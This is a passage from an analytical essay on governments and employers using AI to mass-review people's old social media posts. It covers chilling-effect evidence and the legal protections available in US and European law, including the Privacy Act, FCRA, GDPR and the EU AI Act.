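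People in the model then weigh the satisfaction of speaking against the expected penalty. For example, someone's boldness, the weight they give to speaking their mind, might be 2, under an authority that tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and imposes a penalty of 1 for anything above that. With surveillance at 0.1, speaking out is worthwhile for them if they want to express dissent above about 0.45. With surveillance at 1, the threshold is 0.7. The increase in surveillance, with no change in the penalty, therefore leads equally bold people who want to express dissent between about 0.45 and 0.7 to express only the tolerated 0.2.

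The authority in this model also tries to limit the burden of punishing people. In one simulated run with 100,000 people, it first tolerated more and more dissent, because punishing most of the population would have been too great a burden. Then it lowered its tolerance step by step while raising surveillance and penalties. Punishments peaked briefly, and after that almost no dissent was left to punish. In runs where people were bold enough on average, the authority almost never suppressed dissent to that extent and ended up tolerating nearly everything. Daymude and colleagues conclude that early resistance matters most.

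Two assumptions affect how far this carries over to real governments. The first is that the authority never punishes anyone by mistake, which section 5 shows to be unrealistic. The second is that it watches people for free, since the only things that count against it are dissent and punishment. This is close to the truth when reading 2,000 posts costs a few cents, though it would have been a strange assumption to make about the Stasi.

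The main objection to all this is that a government can punish people in large numbers without reading much if colleagues denounce each other, as China's Anti-Rightist Campaign showed (section 2). Cheap automated review gives governments a way to do it in a country where most people refuse to inform.

Screening has fallen far short of "everyone", at least where there are figures. The complaint by the United Auto Workers and two other unions cites an Associated Press report of August 2025 that the U.S. government was reviewing all 55 million foreigners with visas for violations. It also quotes U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which said it had completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. Consulates run their own checks, so the two numbers don't describe the same work, but the gap is wide. The unions argue that the government's AI tools are powerful enough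 to process every visa holder's posts. The title of one analysis they cite, by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls continuous vetting of all visa holders impossible and adds that the threat alone chills speech.

### New rules for old remarks

President Eisenhower's 1953 order to reconsider old loyalty cases could reach only people with a thick FBI file. A government with a speech archive can apply a new rule to everyone in the archive, which costs about 15,000 dollars in section 4's example.

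The closest recent example involved grants instead of posts. In February 2025, U.S. federal agencies began enforcing lists of unwanted words in research documents and grant applications, among them "diversity", "climate change" and "transgender". According to *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), scientists who had used such words came under scrutiny, which endangered their current and future grants. By January 2026 the government had cancelled or suspended 1,996 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, though the paper doesn't establish how many of these were cut because of a listed word. The scientists could not have known which words would be listed when they wrote their proposals.

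A word list is also imprecise. In an economics paper, "equity" may mean shares in a company and "bias" may be a statistical term. Rohner and colleagues had a language model separate such uses from political ones, and a funding agency could do the same. The agency would then wrongly flag fewer people who had written about company shares, and it would find more of the people it was looking for, including those who had avoided the listed words.

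Of the five changes, this one seems to me the hardest to match with anything officials could do before.

Mao's officials judged remarks from May by rules published in June, but they were reviewing a few weeks of recent speech rather than a decade of it.

Automated rereading also changes the choice that speakers face. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, the authority punishes people only for what they say in the current round, so anyone who dislikes a new limit can obey it from the next round on. But a person with ten years of posts can't obey a new rule retroactively. People who are already exposed may keep speaking, since they gain little by going quiet now. Those who aren't yet exposed have to guess what some later government will object to, and may avoid subjects that nobody currently forbids.

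### Starting from the person

An official can also choose the person first and look for a remark afterwards, as probably happened to the Saudi teacher Mohammed al-Ghamdi (section 6). Automated review makes little difference to a single case like his. At five seconds a post, a clerk can read 2,000 posts in less than three hours, and any security service can spare a clerk for that long.

Automated rereading makes more difference to a manager with a whole department. Suppose an unfriendly reader could present one post in a thousand as a breach of the rules. By the formula in section 5, 86 percent of people with 2,000 posts have written at least one such post. If everyone in a department of 200 has posted that much, a manager who wants to get rid of 20 of them will probably find such a post by about 17. Because the remarks and the rule are both real, the dismissals look like ordinary enforcement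 unless somebody notices that about 155 of the other 180 employees have written something similar.

The dismissed employees can look for that themselves. Scoring the public posts of 200 people would cost them about 5 dollars at section 4's rate, so on this point the lower price helps the employees as much as it helps the manager.

### Fewer willing hands

Human readers can protect people by working slowly, leaking the list or refusing to go on, but that protection disappears if a purge no longer needs hundreds of them.

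The evidence from the United States only partly supports this worry. Peter Hatch's analysts (section 6) were short of time, which software can save, but the published testimony doesn't show them refusing the work. The recorded doubts came later in the process, from the State Department's John Armstrong and a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (section 7), and their doubts didn't stop anything.

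The immigration enforcement agency ICE seems to want both software and human readers. In October 2025 it asked companies how they would staff and manage two new teams of analysts to search social media and other sources for leads, and how they would use AI in the work. The unions' complaint also lists contracts from federal spending records. ICE paid $90,354 for ShadowDragon, a program that the agency says searches more than 100 social networks, and $4.2 million for ONYX, which its maker says can track shifts in a person's "sentiment and emotion". The unions allege, but have yet to prove, that these tools have been used to judge old political posts.

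Acting on what the review finds costs as much as before. The government fought Rümeysa Öztürk in several courts, and an immigration judge eventually held that it had not shown legal grounds to deport her. The money Florida paid to settle with the biologist Brittney Brown (section 7) could have covered the cost of having a small model score the posts of about 20 million people. A hospital that dismisses a nurse also has to hire a replacement.

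These burdens fall on police, judges and managers, who can still refuse to act. Refusing may be harder when a case reaches them as a finished report with quotations, dates and a score, for the reasons section 5 gives about human review.

### Smaller searchers

*Red Channels* relied on an index that congressional staff had put together. Today a group the size of the one that produced *Red Channels* could score the posts of thousands of people for about 120 dollars (see section 6). A town council, one wing of a political party or a landlord could afford that too. They can't order a platform to reveal who owns an account, so they would mostly catch people who post under their own names.

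Private groups that use automated review would still need someone with power over the target's job or visa. Canary Mission published profiles for about ten years before the government worked through its list, and the change in 2025 came from the government.

The fall in price also lets citizens review what their rulers have said. If each of a parliament's 600 members has published a million words, GPT-6 Luna could process all of it, roughly 800 million tokens, for about 80 dollars (section 4). A local newspaper could check whether a minister who now calls a policy treason once voted for it. A commission that vets judges could look for past calls to violence. These uses differ from the nurse's case because the people concerned are few, hold power over others and can answer in public. Adrian Severin's guidelines drew a similar line for lustration (section 3). The software still misreads irony,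 though, and a private list-maker can describe almost any list as holding people to account.

### Do people go quiet?

Hans Josef Horchem believed in Hamburg that a few well-chosen examples would frighten as many people as mass punishment. If he was right, a government might get most of what it wants without reading much, and automated reading would matter mainly because it makes the threat believable. The unions quote officials who warned that "EVERYONE should be on notice". People who know that software can read everyone's posts find such a warning more plausible, whether or not the agency uses it.

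The best-known measurement comes from *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), a study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the U.S. National Security Agency. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He then estimated how far the counts after June 2013 departed from the earlier trend. Views fell immediately by almost a million a month, or more than 30 percent.

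The results depend heavily on whether the Hamas article is included, because the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 sent huge numbers of readers to it. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25 percent, and the long-term trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With it, there was no significant change in the trend. Penney had no true control group, since the revelations reached everybody, so he compared the articles with other groups of Wikipedia pages. The study also covers only what people read, so it provides no direct evidence about what they wrote or deleted.

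*Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) examines deleted posts. Wang and Mayer took archived tweets from 2019 and checked in 2022 whether the originals were still online. Hong Kong's national security law (section 6) took effect between the two dates.

| Users' stated location | Tweets deleted from accounts still public | Tweets no longer accessible for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 34.1% | 55.8% |
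| Taipei | 33.9% | 47.5% |
| New York | 28.6% | 45.1% |
| Tokyo | 27.9% | 45.9% |
| Random sample | 15.0% | 45.7% |

Hong Kong users deleted more than twice as many tweets as the random sample. But New Yorkers, who had no such law to fear, deleted nearly twice as many, so most of that gap must have another cause. The last column is a better guide because it also counts tweets that vanished when users closed or locked their accounts. Hong Kong's figure in that column is 8 to 11 points higher than every other group's. Wang and Mayer suggest that some people in Taipei were also worried, since the law covers speech abroad. They did not isolate other causes, such as the end of the 2019 protests. In a separate sample, Hong Kong users' tweets on politically sensitive subjects declined steadily after the law, while their tweets about food, travel and music stayed level. This pattern fits self-censorship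 better than a general loss of interest in Twitter.

The evidence from the United States since 2025 is mostly surveys. The three unions asked their members whether "viewpoint-driven monitoring" had changed how they used social media. Of the 320 noncitizens who had already heard of the monitoring, 264 (83 percent) said it had. Among all respondents who had heard of it, including citizens, 303 said they had removed posts. The unions needed evidence of harm for their lawsuit, and worried members had more reason to answer. Only about 1,000 of the United Auto Workers' nearly one million active and retired members responded. The figures are good evidence that hundreds of people deleted old posts out of fear, but they are not a reliable estimate of the share of noncitizens who did.

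Other surveys have similar weaknesses. The AAPI Equity Alliance reports that 86 percent of international students surveyed by the campaign group Stop AAPI Hate had changed or restricted their social media presence, but the survey had only 87 respondents, according to VnExpress' *Most international students fear for visa status in the US*. In a survey by International House Berkeley, a student residence, nearly nine in ten international students said they were less willing to speak up about subjects such as immigration (The PIE News' *US politics drives international student self-censorship* (2026)).

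The research group Bright Line Watch ran a larger poll, of 760 political scientists, in late April 2025. More than half were avoiding public communication such as social media, as were 78 percent of noncitizens, according to Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025). When asked why, 64 percent named harassment and 26 percent named legal sanctions. Campaigners with a list of names may therefore silence more academics than officials do.

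Such polls can also miss changes in self-censorship over time. In a survey after the Hamas attack of October 2023, 82 percent of U.S.-based Middle East scholars already said that they censored themselves on the Israeli-Palestinian issue, according to the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll. The share was 77 percent in 2026, so the poll shows no rise after the arrests of 2025. But a yes-or-no question can't detect that someone who used to avoid one subject now avoids five. When the poll's *Middle East Scholar Barometer* (2025) asked about change, 61 percent of respondents felt a greater need for caution since President Trump had taken office. That survey ran from 31 January to 19 February, before the first arrests, and 614 of the 3,165 scholars invited replied.

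The statements in lawsuits give more detail on how people deal with their own old posts. One permanent resident, anonymous in the unions' complaint, deleted an entire X account because checking years of posts wasn't feasible. The same person also dropped Palestine from a course. A student on a visa removed everything about Palestine or gender identity before a trip abroad in March 2025. Another withdrew old "likes" and asked the local union to take down its own pictures of campus protests. In The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Someone is watching’*, a student from Barbados describes deleting his X and Facebook accounts after the consulate put his visa application on hold, and still worrying about blog posts supporting Black Lives Matter.

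Others stopped working on certain subjects. In March 2026 a group of technology researchers sued over a policy of refusing visas to people whose work the government regards as censorship of Americans, and described noncitizens living in "pervasive fear" (OPB's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026)). Their lawyers write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers* that some had halted or narrowed their research. Students and professors gave similar testimony in *AAUP v. Rubio*, according to a summary by Duke Law. Plaintiffs choose their witnesses, so these accounts can show that the fear exists and how people respond to it, but not how common it is.

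None of the surveys separates fear of monitoring software from fear of arrest. One union member had read in the news that the government used AI to monitor posts, but everyone in that position had also heard about Mahmoud Khalil's arrest.

### What rulers no longer hear

Silence creates a risk for the government that causes it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for what people do when fear of the consequences of honesty leads them to publicly express views they don't hold. Each person who does this makes others who privately agree with them think they are alone. A regime can then look secure until a small event shows people how many others share their views. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including dissidents.

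In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a dictator, the less he can learn about what they think of him, so he can't tell loyal subjects from frightened ones. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, and said that dictators therefore also buy loyalty with jobs and favours.

Rohner and colleagues measured something like this loss among American economists. They searched the abstracts of 14,412 working papers from 2020 to 2025 for the government's unwanted words, counting only uses that concerned gender, race or the environment. After the lists came out, the chance that a paper contained such a word fell by 7.5 percentage points more at universities that depended heavily on NSF money than at those that did not. The fall also appeared in papers that the NSF had not funded, over which the government had no direct control.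 This is better evidence than the surveys because it records what people did and has a comparison group. It concerns new papers and future grants, so it can't show how people react to a search of their past. But a government that wanted to know what economists had found about climate policy would now learn less from their papers.

Rulers have often accepted the loss of honest information that comes with punishing speech. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported false harvest figures, and after the Anti-Rightist Campaign few people dared to contradict them. The state took more grain than the villages could spare, and tens of millions died in the famine.

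A speech archive may give a ruler a way out of Wintrobe's dilemma, but it works well only once. People wrote the older posts before they had reason to be afraid, so a ruler who reads them learns what people were willing to say in 2016. Once he punishes people for what he finds, they delete what they can and write more carefully, and the honest part of the archive gets older every year.

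## What protection does the law give?

The ban on retroactive punishment probably won't help the nurse in section 1, even though she wrote her comments years before the health ministry adopted its rule. This is because the ban covers crimes, and she has only lost her job.

The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass ex post facto laws, which make an act a crime after someone has done it or increase the penalty afterwards. The Supreme Court limited the ban to criminal matters in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise forbids states to convict anyone for an act that was not an offence at the time. The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a measure is a criminal penalty, whatever the state calls it. In *Welch v. United Kingdom* (1995), it treated the confiscation of a drug dealer's profits as a penalty, although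 the British government called it a preventive measure. But refusing someone a job or visa is rarely similar enough to a criminal penalty for Article 7 to apply.

This matters most for immigrants. Peter Harisiades came to the United States from Greece at 13 and belonged to the Communist Party from 1925 to 1939. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939, in another man's case, that officials could deport only current members. Congress responded in 1940 with a law that covered former members too, and officials used it against Harisiades. In 1952 the Court allowed his deportation by six votes to two, because it regarded deportation as a civil matter, however harsh. It added that older laws had already warned communists of the risk. A court could rule differently for someone who posted about a subject that no law mentioned at the time, because that person had no such warning.

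### Is an old post still speech today?

Prosecutors can get around the ban even in criminal cases by arguing that an author who leaves an old post online is committing the offence now, because the post reaches new readers every day and the author could take it down. A Russian court convicted the photographer Inna Mosina on this theory (section 6).

The argument has some force. If a shopkeeper leaves a sign in the window after the city has banned it, the city can fairly order its removal and fine a shopkeeper who refuses. But the shopkeeper sees the sign every day, whereas few people remember what they posted in 2016. A government that took the argument seriously would announce the new rule and give people time to delete old posts that break it. Under this theory, the offence also ends when the author deletes the post, although a reviewer may still hold a copy (section 4).

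Libel judges dealt with the same question long before the internet. In 1848 the exiled Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a 17-year-old issue of a London newspaper that had insulted him. English judges treated the sale as a fresh publication, so the duke could sue even though the time limit on the original had long passed. American courts instead developed the single-publication rule, under which an edition counts as published once, on the day it first appears. New York's highest court extended this rule to websites in *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), a case about a government report posted online more than a year before the plaintiff filed his claim. The judges feared that otherwise every visit to a page would restart the time limit and publishers could be sued indefinitely. England adopted a similar rule for defamation in 2013.

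Libel rules don't bind prosecutors, but another American precedent does. Robert Toussie failed to register for military service when he turned 18 in 1959. The government charged him eight years later, arguing that he had committed the offence anew each day he stayed unregistered. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1970, holding that courts should treat an offence as continuing only if the law's wording compels it or the nature of the crime makes clear that Congress intended it. The usual five-year limit for federal crimes had therefore run out.

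In Europe, *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015) is less protective. The European Court let Czech judges apply a newer law to a series of domestic assaults, some committed before it took effect, but it relied on the fact that the earlier assaults had also been crimes. Mosina's rainbow flags had been lawful, so she would have a good argument in Strasbourg, but she can't make it there because Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022.

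Limitation periods protect people mainly against prosecution and lawsuits. No general time limit stops a consulate from refusing someone a visa, or an employer from rejecting them, over an old remark.

### Working for the government

The First Amendment protects Americans who work for the government, or want to, and it covers an old lawful remark as much as a recent one. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor at the University of Buffalo, refused to sign a certificate about communist ties, and the university did not renew his contract. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York's loyalty rules for teachers. It held that the state could not exclude people for belonging to the Communist Party unless they shared the party's unlawful aims, and could not make a public job conditional on giving up constitutional rights.

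In 1968, *Pickering v. Board of Education* set the test that judges still use. An Illinois school board had dismissed the teacher Marvin Pickering for a letter to a local newspaper about the board's spending on sports. Judges first ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its services. Under a later case, the employer still wins if it shows that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

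Old speech should do well in that weighing, since years without trouble are evidence that the remark doesn't disrupt the work. But a list-maker can create the disruption by publishing the remark again. In 2019 a private group called the Plain View Project published thousands of Facebook posts by police officers in eight places. They included posts disparaging Muslims that Juan Hernandez, a Phoenix sergeant, had written in 2013 and 2014, and the city moved to discipline him. A federal appeals court revived his lawsuit in 2022, holding that offensive posts can address public concerns and leaving the lower court to weigh the evidence of disruption. If public anger always counted as disruption, anyone able to organise a few hundred complaints could have an official dismissed, as happened after the killing of Charlie Kirk (section 7). The settlements in the Kirk cases suggest that public employers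 did not expect to win that argument.

Public employees from hospital nurses to federal scientists can use these precedents, and the Supreme Court has also barred officials from hiring for ordinary government jobs by party loyalty. The precedents don't cover what employees say as part of their duties, and they give weaker protection to people in policymaking posts. A rejected applicant must also prove why the employer chose someone else. Most federal employees must take their complaints, even constitutional ones, to the Merit Systems Protection Board first.

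An older case, *United States v. Lovett* (1946), concerned a law that punished people by name. In 1943 Martin Dies, who chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee, named 39 federal employees he considered subversive. After a committee had investigated, Congress passed a law forbidding the government to pay three of them, including Robert Morss Lovett, a former English professor. Their agencies kept them at work for a while anyway, and the three sued for their wages. The Supreme Court held that the law was a bill of attainder, meaning a punishment imposed by a legislature without a trial. The Court therefore counted exclusion from public employment as punishment here, although it usually doesn't under the ex post facto clause.

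*Lovett* could help people whom a legislature singled out from a list of old posts, because the ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures. Officials chose the people whom Peter Hatch's analysts looked up on the Canary Mission website (section 6), so *Lovett* would not have helped them.

### The ban on keeping files about speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies more directly to mass review than any of these precedents. Section 552a(e)(7) bars a federal agency from maintaining a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", and the Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using. An agency that scored Americans' old political posts and saved the results would be keeping such records, whether or not anyone lost a job.

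The ban has three exceptions. Congress can expressly authorise the records, the person concerned can consent, or the records can be "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". Courts disagree on whether the last exception still covers a record after the activity that justified collecting it has ended. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1996 that the FBI may keep a record that was relevant when agents collected it. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states held that keeping the record must itself serve an authorised law enforcement activity, and ordered the FBI to destroy a 2004 memo on the editors of the website Antiwar.com. Under the Washington ruling, an agency could keep a file from a brief inquiry and reread it twenty years later.

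The Act defines "individual" as a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. Mahmoud Khalil, who had a green card, could in principle have used it against the report on him, but Rümeysa Öztürk, who was on a student visa, could not. The Act does not limit what files private list-makers keep, and the ban does not stop an official from reading a website without making a record. People who sue for money must show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully.

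Courts have let some Privacy Act claims proceed against the government over access to personal records by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led. A New York judge did so in April 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and a Virginia court did so in July 2026, according to EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026). Those suits concern the disclosure of personnel and payment records, so neither tests the ban on files about speech.

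### Working for a private company

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American company may generally refuse to hire someone over a political opinion. The most useful federal law for applicants is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers screening reports compiled by outside firms such as Ferretly and Fama (section 7). The employer must get the applicant's written permission for the report. Before rejecting an applicant because of it, the employer must give them a copy so they can dispute mistakes. The screening firm must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, which gives an applicant matched to the wrong account grounds to sue.

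The seven-year limit that Fama cites comes from the same Act. With some exceptions, such as criminal convictions, a report may not include adverse information more than seven years old. But the limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay 75,000 dollars a year or more, an amount Congress set in 1996. Most registered nurses in the United States now earn more than that, so even there the nurse could be rejected over comments from 2016. None of these rules apply if a manager types her name into a search engine.

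Some states restrict what employers may do about conduct outside work. The laws differ so much that the nurse's protection would depend on where she lived.

| State | What an employer may not punish | Would it cover the nurse's comments? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Running for office, campaigning for a candidate or raising money for a party | No, because she only gave an opinion |
| Connecticut | Speech that the First Amendment would protect against the government, unless it disrupts the work | Probably, but only once she had the job |
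| Colorado | Firing someone for lawful activity outside work, with exceptions for the demands of the job | Probably, but only once she had the job |
| North Dakota | Lawful activity off the premises outside working hours, unless it conflicts with essential business interests | Probably, even as an applicant |

Many states have no such law. Even in North Dakota, she would have to find out that the comments were the reason.

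### Foreigners in the United States

People who apply for a visa from abroad have almost no protection. In 1969 the government refused to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited to speak at American universities, under a law that barred foreigners who advocated communism in writing. Professors who wanted to hear him sued. The Supreme Court decided in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) that the government needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", and that judges should not weigh that reason against the professors' right to listen.

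Two documentary film organisations challenged the visa form that asks for account names (section 6), and their case failed for a similar reason. In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed it in *Doc Society v. Pompeo* because Congress and the president have wide discretion over immigration. *Doc Society v. Rubio*, by the organisations' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists the case as concluded after an appeals court opinion in June 2025, and the form still has the question. An applicant refused a visa over old posts is therefore unlikely to get help from an American court.

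Foreigners already in the country have done much better in recent lawsuits. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the government argued that they do not have the same speech rights as citizens. Judge William Young answered "yes, they do", according to the AAUP, which won the case. He based his September 2025 ruling on the officials' intention to silence people (section 6), which the plaintiffs could prove only with rare evidence from a nine-day trial.

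According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Young's order of 22 January 2026 declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. He also added a "sanction" that would let members of the AAUP and of the Middle East Studies Association quickly challenge any change for the worse in their immigration status. The appeals court suspended the sanction, which was the part of the order an individual professor could have used most easily. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) dates the government's latest brief to 29 October. The written arguments are now complete, but the appeals court has not yet set a hearing date.

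Young set aside an unwritten policy, but officials can still begin proceedings against a protester and give a reason other than the protester's speech. The protester must then show that the speech was the real reason.

A California lawsuit challenged two laws the government had used. One lets officials deport someone whose presence the Secretary of State considers harmful to foreign policy, and the other lets the secretary revoke a visa at any time. In the first law, Congress generally protected foreigners from deportation over what they believe, say or join, including in the past, as long as American law allows it. The secretary can override that protection by personally finding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, as Marco Rubio did in Khalil's case.

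The student newspaper The Stanford Daily and an anonymous student on a visa sued in August 2025. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, decided on 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that both provisions violate the First and Fifth Amendments when officials enforce them because of protected speech. The government had told her that it did not dispute Young's findings of fact, which will make it hard to argue on appeal from her ruling that the arrests had nothing to do with opinions.

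The newspaper won six of its eight claims, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* (2026). Wise issued a declaratory judgment, which the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026) describes as a formal legal finding. The judgment settles the dispute between the parties, and other students can cite it but can't enforce it. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to expedite the case, as Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports. The most difficult precedent for the plaintiffs in either appeal is probably Harisiades's case, because the Supreme Court rejected his free speech argument too.

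The third ruling concerns the policy of refusing visas over past work that the government regards as censorship (section 8). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the policy put disinformation researchers and fact-checkers at risk, and in December 2025 the government extended it to permanent residents, whom it could then deport. When the Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued, the government replied that the group had suffered no injury (Law360, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*).

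On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably places an unlawful burden on the speech of researchers in the United States, according to Reuters reporter Raymond. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to censor. But the policy also covered private researchers and advocates, and he found that these unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the legitimate ones. The two sides still disagree about what his order covers, and the coalition has asked him to clarify it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

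All three rulings concern what the government does to people after finding their speech. Only *UAW v. State Department*, the lawsuit by three labour unions, challenges the searching itself. It faces the obstacle of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that the defendant caused. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the U.S. Army for collecting information about civilians, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not sue merely because knowing about the files made them afraid to speak.

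The government asked the judge to dismiss the unions' case, arguing that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Secrecy strengthens this defence, since people who don't know whether software has read their posts can't easily show that it has hurt them. The unions argue that the government coerces people into silence by publicly threatening to deport them for their views, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the complaint. The activists in *Laird* could not point to such a threat.

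On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls it their first major ruling. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The unions must still prove what the government's tools do, and they may now be able to demand documents about those tools.

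### Teachers and applicants in Europe

European judges considered the problem in a case that arose from the Radicals Decree (section 2). Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and had been a civil servant for life since 1979. The state suspended her in 1986 and later dismissed her because she was active in the German Communist Party. Nobody had complained about her teaching or accused her of influencing her pupils.

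In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to nine, that Germany had violated a teacher's freedom of expression and association by dismissing her for her political party activities. The court accepted that Germany could demand loyalty from its civil servants, given its history. But it found dismissal too severe for a teacher whose job carried no security risk and whose party was legal, especially as she had almost no chance of teaching elsewhere.

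Civil servants in all the Convention's member states can cite the judgment, and it protects them even if their opinions are current and well known. However, the Court stressed that Vogt already had her post. In two German cases from 1986, it had ruled against the people who brought them because it saw the disputes as being about access to the civil service, to which the Convention gives no right. Most people who undergo loyalty checks are job applicants, so the judgment does not cover most of the people whom West Germany rejected. Winning a case can also take years, as with the lustration judgments (section 3). The Court ruled nine years after Vogt's suspension, and by then Lower Saxony had already taken her back.

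### Data protection

European data protection rules apply earlier, when someone collects and reads the posts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies, and anyone whose data they process can complain to a regulator or sue. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. The ban would therefore also cover using a model to guess an applicant's politics from posts about food and bicycles.

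The exception that matters most for a speech archive lifts the ban for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The ministry would say that the nurse did this by commenting under her own name on an open website. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court interpreted the exception narrowly and required a clear choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. A post shared with friends, like the one for which Maria Ruhtenberg lost her job in Iowa, would not qualify.

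The Court went further in *Schrems v. Meta* (2024). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that even if he had made his orientation public by doing so, Meta could not use this to justify processing other data about it obtained from outside apps and websites. By the same reasoning, the nurse's public comments on the alliance would not entitle the ministry to search for her pseudonymous account and read her political views there.

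The Court also held that Meta could not use all the data it held for advertising without limits on time or type, because of data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may process only the data its purpose requires. The principle should also apply to a search of everything an applicant has ever posted. A ministry would argue that checking loyalty is a more important purpose than advertising, and the Court has not ruled on that argument.

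Under the GDPR, the searcher needs a legal basis even when the data are public, and normally has to tell people that it holds data about them. People can also ask for a copy. These duties address the main weakness of the American rules, under which rejected applicants often don't learn what happened. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as such a decision if a company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. An employer therefore could not avoid the rule by having a manager routinely approve rejections based on low scores.

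But the regulation doesn't cover national security, where governments would most like to place loyalty screening. Police and prosecutors follow a separate directive that lets them process political opinions only when strictly necessary, and only if a law authorises it, someone's vital interests are at stake, or the person has made the data public. Regulators also struggle to enforce the rules against list-makers abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI 30.5 million euros in 2024 for building a face database from photos on the internet, and the company replied that EU law did not apply to it.

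### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds rules about the software itself. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned social scoring, in which people are rated over time by their social behaviour or personal traits and the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The review in section 4 looks much like social scoring. It turns years of posts into one number per person, and a hospital then uses a comment on foreign policy to decide who may nurse patients. A ministry would reply that the Act still allows lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and that enforcing the ministry's loyalty rule is such a purpose. No court seems to have decided whether the ban covers this kind of review.

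The Act also bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but the ban does not cover text. An employer may not use a model to infer from an applicant's photograph that she is a socialist, but it might still be able to use one to infer this from her posts.

Other systems are legal but "high-risk". These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that helps officials examine visa, asylum and residence applications. Providers will have to test accuracy, keep logs, and design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively and are made aware of automation bias (section 5). Those who use the system must tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

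These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030. Until the duties apply, an applicant in Europe has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The Act applies to companies and governments outside the EU if they use the system's output there, so it would cover an American screening firm that rated candidates for a Munich hospital. It almost certainly would not cover an American consulate that screened the same candidates for U.S. visas. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. In Brandenburg, where the state asks the domestic intelligence service about future civil servants (section 7), the service could therefore search old posts with software that the hiring office would have to test, log and explain if it ran the searches itself.

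## What can speakers, platforms and AI developers do?

Most of the legal protections in section 9 help only after an official has acted. The nurse in section 1 would be safer if reviewers couldn't find her comments, couldn't tell that she wrote them, or couldn't get a machine to judge them.

### Deleting and locking

If she deletes the comments, later searches that read only live pages will miss them. Deletion doesn't help against anyone who already has a copy, for example from the bulk files of Reddit comments (section 4) or the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages. A reviewer can also compare a copy with the live site to list the posts that people thought worth hiding. The study of deleted tweets from Hong Kong (section 8) used the same comparison to measure fear, and a security service could use it to find suspects.

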